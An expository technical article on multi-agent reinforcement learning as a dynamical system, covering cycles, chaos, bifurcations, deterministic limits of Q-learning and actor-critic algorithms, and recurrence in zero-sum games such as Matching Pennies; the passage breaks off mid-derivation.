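# Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a dynamical system: cycles, chaos and sensitivity to starting conditions and parameters

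## Learning agents as a dynamical system

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. Theory can often guarantee where learning ends for a single agent, but there is no such general guarantee for several. Their joint behaviour may settle, cycle, end in one of several outcomes depending on where it began, or wander without ever repeating. A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule that moves the system from one state to another. Learning agents can be treated as a dynamical system whose state is everything they have learned so far and whose rule is learning itself.

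### A single learner

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions: for each situation in the environment, a probability for each available action. Its goal is a high return, meaning the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Since the agent usually does not know how the environment works, it keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation, a running guess at the return that follows from that action. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this type, corrects the guess after every step:

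$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s′* the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future reward. The term in brackets is the gap between what the agent has just experienced and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. Many algorithms turn the estimates into a policy with the Boltzmann, or softmax, rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$. The choice is nearly random when the exploration temperature *T* is high and favours the action with the highest estimate when *T* is low.

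Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy under certain conditions, a result that Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) recount in their survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. The agent must update every pair of situation and action often enough, and the learning rate must shrink towards zero. The environment must also be a Markov decision process, in which the odds of the next situation and reward depend only on the present situation and action, and do not change over time.

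### Games and equilibria

A stochastic game extends this model to several agents that act at once. The rewards and the next situation depend on their joint action. If there is only one situation, a payoff table describes the whole game. In Matching Pennies, the first agent (rows) wins if the two coins match, and the second (columns) wins if they differ. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

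| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, and its agents can gain or lose together.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), even though both agents would get 3 if they cooperated. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in fixed actions. If the second agent plays heads with probability *q*, heads gives the first agent an average reward of 2*q* − 1 and tails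 gives it 1 − 2*q*. Unless *q* is one half, one action is better for the first agent, and once it plays that action, the second agent can gain by changing its policy. The only equilibrium is for both agents to play heads and tails with equal probability.

An equilibrium is a property of a joint policy, though, and its definition doesn't determine whether agents that start from a different joint policy will ever reach it by learning.

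### The moving-target problem

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. The agents don't need to know what the others did, and the resources required grow only linearly with the number of agents. Joint-action learners estimate a value for each combination of all the agents' actions, so they must observe those actions and keep tables that grow exponentially with that number.

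Agents that learn independently can change each other's returns as they learn. Suppose that in Matching Pennies the first agent always plays heads and the second plays heads 80 per cent of the time. The first agent earns 0.6 per round. The second agent is losing, so it learns to play heads only 20 per cent of the time, and the first agent's earnings fall to −0.6 although its own policy has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that, in general, an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy and the objective environment stay fixed, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer apply. This is usually called non-stationarity or the moving-target problem.

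If the other agents had fixed policies, an independent learner could average over their actions and would face an ordinary Markov decision process, where the guarantee holds. When the other agents learn too, that average changes, partly in response to the learner's own earlier actions, so the current situation and action are no longer enough to predict the next reward. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that this disturbance is unlike the random noise that statistical methods approximate easily, because it comes from the structured learning of the other agents. In the example above, the second agent moved away from the behaviour that the first was exploiting, and more data would not have averaged out that change.

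According to an earlier overview of the theory, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may fail to converge outside several special settings, yet they often perform satisfactorily in practice. Single-agent theory cannot be used to predict whether they will fail or perform well.

### States, flows and maps

The target moves only from the standpoint of one agent. Put the policies or value estimates of all the agents into one list *x*, and the rule that updates the list stays the same from one update to the next, as long as the learning rates and temperatures are constant. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write two learners in this way as a coupled system. With the randomness left out and the notation shortened, it reads

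$$\theta^1_{h+1} = g^1(\theta^1_h, \theta^2_h), \qquad \theta^2_{h+1} = g^2(\theta^1_h, \theta^2_h),$$

where θ¹ and θ² are what each agent has learned after *h* updates. The appearance of both in each equation is the moving-target problem in mathematical form.

From here on, "state" means this joint list, not a situation in the environment. For two agents that choose heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, the state is a point (*p*, *q*) in a square. A trajectory is the path of states that follows from one starting point. The state can change in discrete steps, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$, which is called a map, or continuously, $dx/dt = f(x)$, which is called a flow. Learning algorithms update in discrete steps, so they are maps, but if the steps are very small, a flow is a good approximation and much easier to analyse. The choice between a map and a flow can affect whether chaos is possible. A smooth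 flow in a plane cannot be chaotic, because its trajectories cannot cross, whereas a map can be chaotic with a single variable.

### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. There are three main types:

- a stable fixed point, a joint state that learning leaves unchanged and to which nearby states return;
- a stable limit cycle, an isolated closed loop around which the agents' policies run for ever;
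- a chaotic or "strange" attractor, a bounded set on which the motion never repeats and small differences grow.

Some cycles are not limit cycles. Under the replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary biology that are derived in the next section, Matching Pennies has a family of nested loops around the even-odds equilibrium. A small push moves the agents to a neighbouring loop, and they stay there because none of the loops attracts nearby trajectories.

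When a system has several attractors, its starting point can determine which one it reaches, so Rudd-Jones and colleagues go too far in describing attractors as places towards which a system moves regardless of its initial conditions. Each attractor has a basin of attraction, the set of all starting points that lead to it, which, according to lecture notes from MIT, includes the attractor itself. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other does. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter picks it with probability above 2/3. If both start with a 0.67 probability of hunting stag and gradually shift towards whichever action pays more, they end up hunting stag together, but if both start at 0.66, they end up hunting hare. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, as is the point where both hunt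 stag with probability exactly 2/3, but that point is unstable, so learners will not stay near it.

### The Jacobian test and bifurcations

The stability of a fixed point depends on what happens to a very small displacement *u* from it. The Jacobian *J* is the matrix of partial derivatives of the rule at that point; each entry measures how strongly a change in one variable affects the motion of another. Close to the fixed point, a flow obeys $du/dt = Ju$ and a map obeys $u_{t+1} = Ju_t$. The eigenvalues λ of *J* determine how displacements grow or shrink along particular directions. In a flow, the displacement changes as $e^{\lambda t}$, so it dies out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. In a map, each step multiplies it by λ, so it dies out if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. A single eigenvalue beyond the limit makes the point unstable, and complex eigenvalues add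 rotation. If no eigenvalue is beyond the limit but at least one lies exactly on it, the test is inconclusive.

The two versions of the test can give different results for what looks like the same learning rule. For example, a policy variable that returns to its resting value according to $du/dt = -4u$ has the eigenvalue −4 as a flow, so it is stable. An algorithm following this rule in steps of size α has the eigenvalue 1 − 4α. With α = 0.1, each update leaves 60 per cent of the displacement. With α = 0.4, each update overshoots the resting value, but the displacement still shrinks. With α = 0.6, each overshoot is 40 per cent larger than the last, so the algorithm is unstable.

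The loss of stability at α = 0.5 is a simple example of a bifurcation, a change in the number, type or stability of attractors as a parameter crosses a critical value. Mathematicians classify bifurcations by what appears or vanishes. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear or vanish together. In a pitchfork bifurcation, a fixed point typically loses its stability and two new stable ones branch off from it. In period doubling, an alternation between two states replaces a fixed point. In a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a closed loop forms around the fixed point of a map.

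These features also appear outside idealised equations. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), independent Q-learners compete for resources by choosing positions along a line. As the reach of each agent's influence changes, the learners' final positions go through a pitchfork bifurcation at the same critical value as in the gradient-based equations for the game. With three agents and a reach of 0.15, the positions keep oscillating under both Q-learning and gradient-based learning. The paper concludes that the cycles are not an artefact of a particular algorithm. Two learning rules are a small sample for that conclusion, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the oscillation is only a by-product of noisy Q-learning.

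### The Lyapunov exponent

The Jacobian test applies to a single point. For a whole trajectory the corresponding quantity is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two very close trajectories separate. If their distance is *d*(0) at the start and *d*(*t*) later, then

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{d(t)}{d(0)},$$

with *d*(0) small enough for the two to remain close throughout. A system has as many exponents as it has variables. In a flow, as the University of Mississippi's *Lyapunov Exponents* summarises, a fixed-point attractor has only negative ones, a periodic orbit has one equal to zero, and a strange attractor has at least one above zero. A positive exponent is not enough for chaos, since trajectories that fly off to infinity can also separate exponentially. Course notes from UC Santa Cruz therefore define chaos as bounded motion with at least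 one positive exponent.

The largest exponent limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose it is 0.1 per update and the starting policies are known to within one part in a million. The error then reaches 0.1 after about 115 updates. Knowing the starting policies a thousand times more precisely delays this by only 69 updates. In practice, researchers compute exponents over finite stretches and average them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chaos* notes, so their results only approximate the limit in the formula.

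### Three meanings of sensitivity

Writers on multi-agent learning often call a system "sensitive" without saying to what. The word covers three different things.

In **chaos**, trajectories from nearby starting points keep separating exponentially. According to ChaosBook, an online textbook, two trajectories that begin very close together on a strange attractor are soon as far apart as the accessible states allow. Both remain on the same attractor, so long-run averages, such as each agent's mean reward, can be much the same for almost every start, even though nobody can predict what the agents will be doing at a given moment.

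**Multistability** is the presence of several attractors. Sensitivity here means that two nearby starting points on opposite sides of a basin boundary lead to different attractors. The Stag Hunt learners at 0.66 and 0.67 are an example. They are not chaotic, because each pair settles down and any further small disturbance dies out. How hard the outcome is to predict depends on the shape of the boundary. In "Final state sensitivity", Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) related the share of starting points with an uncertain outcome to the fractal dimension of the boundary. That share shrinks as $\varepsilon^{\kappa}$, where ε is the error in the starting point and κ is the dimension of the state space minus that of the boundary. For a smooth curve in a plane, κ is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain share. For a fractal boundary of dimension 1.9 in a plane, κ is 0.1, and halving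 the share requires an error about a thousand times smaller. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of multistable systems, includes smooth and fractal boundaries, as well as "Wada" basins, in which three or more basins share one boundary.

A **bifurcation** occurs when a slight change to a parameter, such as a learning rate or a temperature, changes the kind of outcome the agents reach, even if they start in the same state. For example, a fixed point may become a cycle, or a second attractor may appear. An equally small change away from the critical value may do almost nothing.

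*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) varies two parameters that the agents control and finds saddle-node, period-doubling and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations, coexisting attractors and chaos in a single model. When the model's other parameters fall below a threshold, every starting point leads to the same equilibrium. Two training runs can end differently without chaos, either because they started in different basins of attraction or because random exploration carried one of them across a basin boundary. Showing chaos requires evidence that small differences keep growing while the motion stays bounded.

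### Origins of the approach

The link between learning and dynamical systems came from biology. Evolutionary game theory, which Maynard Smith and Price helped to found in 1973, replaced the perfectly rational player with a population in which the more successful types spread. The equations for such a population can also describe a single learning agent, with each type's share of the population becoming the probability that the agent takes a given action. In 1997 Börgers and Sarin proved that a very simple reinforcement learning rule, Cross learning, follows these equations, known as the replicator dynamics, in the limit of continuous time. Barfuss (2021) writes in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* that their proof opened the tools of dynamical systems theory to the study of collective learning.

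Researchers who knew nonlinear physics soon used its tools to look for behaviour other than convergence. Sato and colleagues found chaotic orbits in replicator equations for learning in 2002. Galla and Farmer found fixed points, limit cycles and chaos in two-player games in 2013, and Sanders and colleagues extended the work to many players in 2018. Rudd-Jones and colleagues object that classical replicator equations assume infinite populations and leave out exploration and other sources of randomness in practical algorithms. How much this matters depends on how the equations are derived from the algorithm.

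## Turning learning algorithms into equations

At each step of a learning algorithm, agents sample their actions from probability distributions, and the environment may also respond at random, so two runs from the same state rarely follow the same path. To get an equation of motion, researchers replace each random update with its average, given what the agents have learned so far. The result is called the deterministic limit of the algorithm. The replacement is exact only under some idealisation, usually infinitely small steps or infinite experience between updates, and the equations depend on which idealisation is used.

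### Cross learning and the replicator dynamics

The derivation is easiest for Cross learning, because the agent keeps no value estimates, only a policy. Take a game with one situation and rewards between 0 and 1, and let $x_i$ be the probability of action *i*. If the agent takes action *j* and receives reward *r*, it makes the changes

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha r (1 - x_j), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i - \alpha r x_i \quad \text{for every other action } i.$$

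The probability of the chosen action increases by an amount proportional to the reward. The other probabilities all shrink by the same percentage, so the total remains 1.

Action *i* gains in the rounds in which the agent takes it, which happens with probability $x_i$, and loses in the others. If $R_i$ is the average reward of action *i* against the other agents' current policies, the average change over one round is

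$$\alpha\Big[x_i R_i (1-x_i) - \sum_{j \ne i} x_j R_j x_i\Big] = \alpha x_i \Big(R_i - \sum_j x_j R_j\Big).$$

The sum on the right is the agent's average reward under its current mix of actions, so an action becomes more likely on average if its own average reward is higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with all payoffs divided by 5, if both agents cooperate half the time, cooperation yields 0.3 on average and defection 0.6, for an overall average of 0.45. With α = 0.1, the probability of cooperation changes by an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.0075 per round. In a single round, however, mutual cooperation raises the probability by 0.03, and defecting against a cooperator lowers it by 0.05.

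Now let α shrink, and measure time so that one unit contains 1/α rounds. The average change becomes

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big(R_i - \sum_j x_j R_j\Big),$$

which is the replicator dynamics. The noise disappears because the random deviations partly cancel. Each one is of order α, and about 1/α of them occur in a unit of time, so together they add up to something of order √α. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved this convergence for a version of a learning model that Bush and Mosteller had introduced in the 1950s.

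The argument holds over any fixed length of time, but not over the infinite future. Under Cross learning, an agent that takes one action with certainty never changes its policy, so over a long run, chance can trap it there even in a game where the replicator dynamics cycle forever. The replicator equation doesn't explore unused actions either, since the factor $x_i$ keeps an action that starts with probability zero at zero.

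### The Boltzmann Q-learning equation

Q-learning takes more work, because the agent learns values and its policy follows from them through the softmax rule. In a game with one situation, the policy is $x_i = e^{Q_i/T} / \sum_j e^{Q_j/T}$. Differentiating it with respect to time gives

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{x_i}{T}\Big(\frac{dQ_i}{dt} - \sum_j x_j \frac{dQ_j}{dt}\Big),$$

so an action becomes more likely when its value rises faster than the average value.

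The next step is to find how fast the values move. Suppose that the agent updates the value of every action in every round, including those it did not take, and that the steps are very small. On average, the Q-learning update then becomes

$$\frac{dQ_i}{dt} = \alpha\,(R_i + \gamma \max_b Q_b - Q_i).$$

Most of this cancels when it goes into the equation for the policy. The term with the discount factor is the same for every action, so it drops out of the difference. The softmax rule also means that $Q_i = T \ln x_i + c$, where *c* is the same for every action and drops out too. What is left contains only probabilities and rewards:

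$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\, x_i \Big(R_i - \sum_j x_j R_j\Big) + \alpha\, x_i \Big(-\ln x_i + \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big).$$

Two groups arrived at this form independently: Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, and Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*. In Sato and Crutchfield's model, agents add up past rewards in a memory that fades at a constant rate, and a separate sensitivity parameter sets how strongly the memory affects their choices. The fading rate divided by the sensitivity acts as the temperature.

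The first half of the equation is the replicator dynamics again, running at speed α/T. This selection term moves probability towards actions whose rewards are above average. The second half is the exploration term, which does not depend on rewards. It moves probability towards actions that are more surprising than average, where −ln $x_i$ measures how surprising it is to see the agent take action *i*. The average surprise over all actions is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when every action is equally likely. In the biological reading, the exploration term corresponds to mutation, which keeps rare types in the population.

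Suppose an agent has two actions, one with a reward 1 lower than the other, and chooses the worse action 1 per cent of the time. The exploration term increases that action's probability at a relative rate of about 4.5α. At *T* = 1, the selection term reduces it at a relative rate of about α, so the probability rises. At *T* = 0.1, selection is ten times stronger, so the probability falls. It never reaches zero, because the exploration term contains −ln $x_i$, which grows without limit as $x_i$ approaches zero.

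The learning rate multiplies both terms. If all agents share the same rate, it affects only how fast they move along a path, while the temperature affects which path they follow.

With two actions the equation becomes simpler still. Let *u* = ln($x_1/x_2$) be the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first action. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \alpha\Big(\frac{R_1 - R_2}{T} - u\Big).$$

The log-odds always move towards the current difference in rewards divided by the temperature, and that difference depends only on what the other agents are doing. The −*u* comes from the exploration term and acts like friction. Sato and Crutchfield used the same change of variables for any number of actions and showed that the flow preserves the volume of any region of starting points if there is no memory decay. Memory decay makes the volume shrink at a constant rate.

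### Where the equation comes to rest

If every action has a positive probability, the policy stops changing only when $R_i - T \ln x_i$ is the same for all actions. Solving for the probabilities gives

$$x_i = \frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}.$$

This condition looks like the softmax rule, but with the actual average rewards against the other agents' policies in place of the estimates. It must hold for all agents at once. A joint policy that satisfies it is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from behavioural game theory that helps explain why people in experiments deviate systematically from Nash equilibria. At this equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one.

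In the Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs, cooperating earns 1 + *c* less than defecting if the other agent cooperates with probability *c*. At *T* = 1, the condition is therefore $c = 1/(1 + e^{1+c})$, which gives *c* ≈ 0.227. The equilibrium approaches mutual defection as the temperature falls towards zero, and even odds for both agents as the temperature rises. In Matching Pennies, the equilibrium is at even odds at every temperature.

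This equilibrium is also the point at which each agent's policy maximises its average reward plus *T* times the policy's entropy, given what the others do. Barfuss expresses this as minimising a "free energy". A single agent with constant rewards moves steadily towards that maximum and stops there. With several agents, each agent's maximum moves as the others learn, so the stability of the equilibrium has to be worked out game by game.

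### Update frequencies and a change to the algorithm

Ordinary Q-learning does not update every value in every round. It updates only the value of the action the agent has just taken, so the average change in $Q_i$ carries an extra factor $x_i$:

$$\alpha\, x_i\,(R_i + \gamma \max_b Q_b - Q_i).$$

An agent that cooperates 1 per cent of the time updates its estimate of the value of cooperating once for every 99 updates to its estimate for defecting. With the extra factor, the discount term and the constant *c* no longer cancel, so the action probabilities alone cannot describe how the policies change. Two agents with the same policy can later behave differently if one's value estimates are higher overall.

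*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) points out that Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts made the assumption implicitly, and that some later papers still do not mention it. The assumption is easy to miss in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* (Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield), which starts from a rule that adds a reward only to the memory of the chosen action. In the paper's continuous equation, however, the memory of each action grows at that action's full average reward, no matter how seldom the agent takes it.

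Kaisers and Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm instead of the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning multiplies the learning rate by β/$x_i$, where β is a small constant, so that rare actions get larger steps. With β = 0.01, an action taken 80 per cent of the time has a multiplier of 0.0125, and one taken 20 per cent of the time has a multiplier of 0.05. Multiplying each by how often the action is taken gives 0.01 in both cases, so the two values now move equally fast on average. The multiplier is capped at 1, because a very rare action would otherwise get an enormous step. The correction is therefore incomplete for actions with a probability below β.

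Kaisers and Tuyls argued that the modified algorithm was also better behaved. According to Bloembergen and colleagues, researchers have since proved that it converges in games with two players and two actions. The proof does not apply to ordinary Q-learning. Goll and colleagues kept the original algorithm and put the update frequencies back into the equations, which can make a stable fixed point unstable. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues seek a mathematically rigorous link between stochastic multi-agent learning and replicator–mutator dynamics, which also combine selection with mutation.

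### Several situations and large batches

In a stochastic game, the value of an action depends on the situations it leads to, and how often each situation arises depends on everyone's policies. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) handles this by separating two time scales, interaction and adaptation. The agents keep their policies fixed for *K* rounds while they collect a batch of experience. For each pair of situation and action, they then average the gap between experienced and expected value over every time that pair occurred. They update once, discard the batch and start again.

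As *K* grows towards infinity, these averages approach exact expectations, provided that the agents keep returning to every situation. The update of each agent becomes

$$x(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{x(s,a)\, e^{\alpha \delta(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b x(s,b)\, e^{\alpha \delta(s,b)/T}}, \qquad \delta(s,a) = (1-\gamma) R(s,a) + \gamma M(s,a) - T \ln x(s,a).$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the average immediate reward and *M*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the best action in the situation that follows. The factor 1 − γ only puts values on the same scale as rewards. The last term of δ again produces exploration. It raises the old probabilities to the power 1 − α before the new rewards take effect, which flattens the policy a little at each update. With α = 1, the old policy would have no direct effect, and the agent would switch immediately to a softmax reply.

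Using batches also removes the problem of unequal update frequencies. An agent that takes an action in only 1 per cent of a very large batch still has plenty of data on it, and because the algorithm averages separately for each action, every value changes at each update. The equation for ordinary Q-learning relied on this as a hidden assumption, but it is true of the batch algorithm. In a game with one situation, the discount factor drops out, as before, and Goll and colleagues note that small steps then lead back to the Boltzmann Q-learning equation.

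Other algorithms need only small changes to these equations. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, values the next situation by the action the agent actually takes there instead of the best one, so *M* becomes an average over the agent's own policy. An actor-critic algorithm has an "actor" that holds the policy and a separate "critic" that estimates how good each situation is. The version that Barfuss and colleagues analyse has no exploration term, so nothing pulls the agents back from the edges of the policy space.

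### A fast critic and a slow actor

Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, restore exploration by giving each agent a bonus for entropy, a common device in practical algorithms. The agents maximise their discounted reward plus η times their entropy. The derivation now involves three speeds:

1. The agents interact many times under fixed policies, which averages out the noise.
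2. The critic learns much faster than the actor, so its estimate *V*(*s*) settles at the true value of each situation under the current policies before those policies have moved much.
3. The actor changes its policy in small steps, using the advantage of each action, the difference between the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking it and *V*(*s*).

The result is a flow with a familiar shape:

$$\frac{dx(s,a)}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\, x(s,a)\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] + \frac{\alpha\eta}{T}\, x(s,a)\big[-\ln x(s,a) - H(s)\big],$$

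where *H*(*s*) is the entropy of the agent's policy in situation *s*. The softmax temperature *T* now affects only the speed, and η has taken over the job of balancing selection against exploration. With η above zero, the interior fixed points are quantal response equilibria in which *x*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$. With η = 0, a joint policy in which every agent always picks a single action in each situation is stable exactly when each of those actions is strictly better than the alternatives.

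This equation differs from the algorithm printed in the paper. The printed actor update includes the derivative of the logarithm of the policy, which for a softmax policy contributes a factor proportional to 1 − *x*(*s*, *a*). The policy equation omits this factor, so it describes an actor that adds the advantage and the entropy bonus directly to its preference for each action. Keeping the factor would generally move the fixed points away from quantal response equilibria.

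### What the limits leave out

The limits do not all discard the same things, as the table shows.

| Limit | Sampling noise | Uneven update frequencies | Finite steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross learning (Börgers and Sarin) | averaged out | no separate values to update | lost |
| Boltzmann Q-learning (Tuyls and colleagues; Sato and Crutchfield) | averaged out | assumed away | lost |
| Batch learning (Barfuss and colleagues) | averaged out | evened out by the algorithm | kept |
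| Actor-critic (Geng and colleagues) | averaged out | evened out by the algorithm | lost |

The effect of the noise depends on batch size. A plain batch does not guarantee accurate estimates of future value, so Barfuss built an algorithm with two tables of values. One determines the agent's actions and stays fixed during the batch, while the other keeps improving its estimates until the batch ends. Barfuss compared ten runs of this algorithm with the equations over 100 policy updates in several small environments. In one, a single agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may degrade the environment. With batches of 50, the agent never learned to play safe while the environment was in good condition, as it did in the equations. With batches of 500, it learned to, but followed a different path from the equations. With batches of 5,000, the paths matched almost perfectly.

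The same happened with two agents. In a version of Matching Pennies with two situations, batches of 2,500 interactions were enough for a good match when the equations led to a fixed point, but 5,000 were needed when they led to a periodic orbit. Later updates correct small errors near a stable fixed point, but on an orbit the errors can move the agents along it too fast or too slowly. Goll and colleagues report good agreement at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 interactions per update.

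A hundred updates with batches of 5,000 interactions take half a million rounds, even for problems with only two situations and two actions. Errors in the estimated rewards shrink as 1/√*K*, so halving them takes four times as much data. Barfuss found that errors in the value estimates shrink more slowly. Geng and colleagues also found that their equations closely matched simulated agents, except where chaos amplified the remaining noise.

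With an infinite batch, independent agents that started out knowing nothing about each other respond as if they had a perfect model of the environment and of everyone's current policy. Barfuss argues that the equations therefore describe joint-action learners, even though they come from an algorithm for independent ones. The agents are still not strategic in the game-theoretic sense, because each responds to what the others do now without anticipating how they will learn.

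Finite steps can change the kind of behaviour as well as its speed. Barfuss and colleagues ran their map for two Q-learners in the same version of Matching Pennies, with a discount factor of 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.02, the agents settled at even odds after about 600 updates. At 0.8, they overshot and entered a periodic orbit. In the continuous equation, raising a learning rate that both agents share would only have taken them to the same point sooner.

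All four limits also assume that the agent stores a separate entry for each action in each situation. Most modern systems instead use function approximation, typically a neural network, in which one set of parameters determines the policy in every situation. An update for one situation then changes behaviour in others, and the dynamics depend on the network's architecture, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Using larger batches or smaller steps does not remove that dependence.

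## Cycles in two-action competitive games

Two agents with opposite interests and two actions each are the simplest learners that fail to converge. Their state is a point in a square, so it is possible to calculate exactly where learning takes them and how a small change to the algorithm alters the outcome.

### The loops of Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, let *x* be the probability that the first agent plays heads, and let *y* be the same probability for the second. For the first agent, who wants the coins to match, heads is ahead of tails by 2(2*y* − 1) on average. For the second agent, heads is behind by 2(2*x* − 1). The replicator dynamics become

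$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Suppose that both agents start by favouring heads. The first agent is winning, so it plays heads more often, while the second shifts towards tails. Once *y* drops below one half, tails becomes the better action for the first agent, and *x* starts to fall too. When *x* drops below one half, the second agent shifts back towards heads, and eventually the first agent follows. The two probabilities cycle around the point where both equal one half.

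The description so far fits a spiral as well as a closed loop. To decide between them, take the product *V* = *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) and differentiate its logarithm:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln V = 2(1-2x)(2y-1) - 2(1-2y)(2x-1) = 0.$$

The two terms cancel, so *V* never changes. It equals 1/16 when both agents play at even odds and zero on the edges of the square, and each value in between belongs to one closed loop. Agents that start at (0.8, 0.5) have *V* = 0.04. They pass through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to their starting point. During each cycle, the first agent's average reward swings between 0.2 and −0.2.

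Close to even odds, with *u* = *x* − ½ and *v* = *y* − ½, the equations reduce to *du*/*dt* = *v* and *dv*/*dt* = −*u*, and the Jacobian has the eigenvalues *i* and −*i*. Their real part is zero, so the Jacobian test is inconclusive, and the conserved quantity is needed to show that the loops close. A small loop takes 2π units of time, or about 6.3. Larger loops take longer, because the factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) slow the agents down near the edges. Because the real part is zero, an extra term in the equations, however small, can turn the loops into spirals, either inward or outward.

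### Recurrence in zero-sum games

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this behaviour occurs across a family of algorithms known as Follow the Regularized Leader. An agent using one of these algorithms adds up the reward each action would have earned so far, then plays the policy with the highest expected total minus a penalty. This penalty, the regulariser, stops the policy from jumping to whichever action has the highest total. In continuous time, a penalty based on entropy gives the replicator dynamics, and a quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

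By the theorem, if a two-player zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both agents use all of their actions, then almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence.

Matching Pennies is small enough to show how the proof works. Let *a* and *b* be the log-odds of heads for the two agents, so that *a* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Then

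$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2(2y-1), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2(2x-1).$$

The speed of *a* depends only on the second agent and the speed of *b* only on the first, so a patch of starting points in the (*a*, *b*) plane may change shape but keeps its area. This rules out attractors, because an attractor would shrink the patch. The proof also needs a conserved quantity to keep the trajectories bounded, which in Matching Pennies is −½ ln *V*. A patch that keeps its area inside a bounded region must eventually overlap its earlier positions, and Poincaré's theorem of 1890 uses this to show that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. With two variables the agents return exactly, though with more actions they may only come close.

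The result also holds when the two agents use different regularisers, and for networks of agents that play zero-sum games with their neighbours. If a two-player zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the agents first abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep cycling among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each agent plays one fixed action.

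*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extends the recurrence result to games with several moves and hidden information, again assuming an interior equilibrium. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends it beyond zero-sum games. A game is harmonic if it has a fully mixed joint policy such that, whatever policies the agents are using, the gains each agent would make by switching alone to its part of that joint policy, suitably weighted, add up to zero.

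*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) proves that, under recurrent dynamics, no continuous measure of the agents' policies can keep rising or keep falling, because it must return close to its old value whenever the policies do. A learning curve based only on the current policies therefore cannot show steady progress.

### Why the averages are at equilibrium

Although the agents never settle, their average behaviour does. Integrating the equation for *a* from time 0 to time *t* gives

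$$\frac{1}{t}\int_0^t (2y-1)\,ds = \frac{a(t)-a(0)}{2t}.$$

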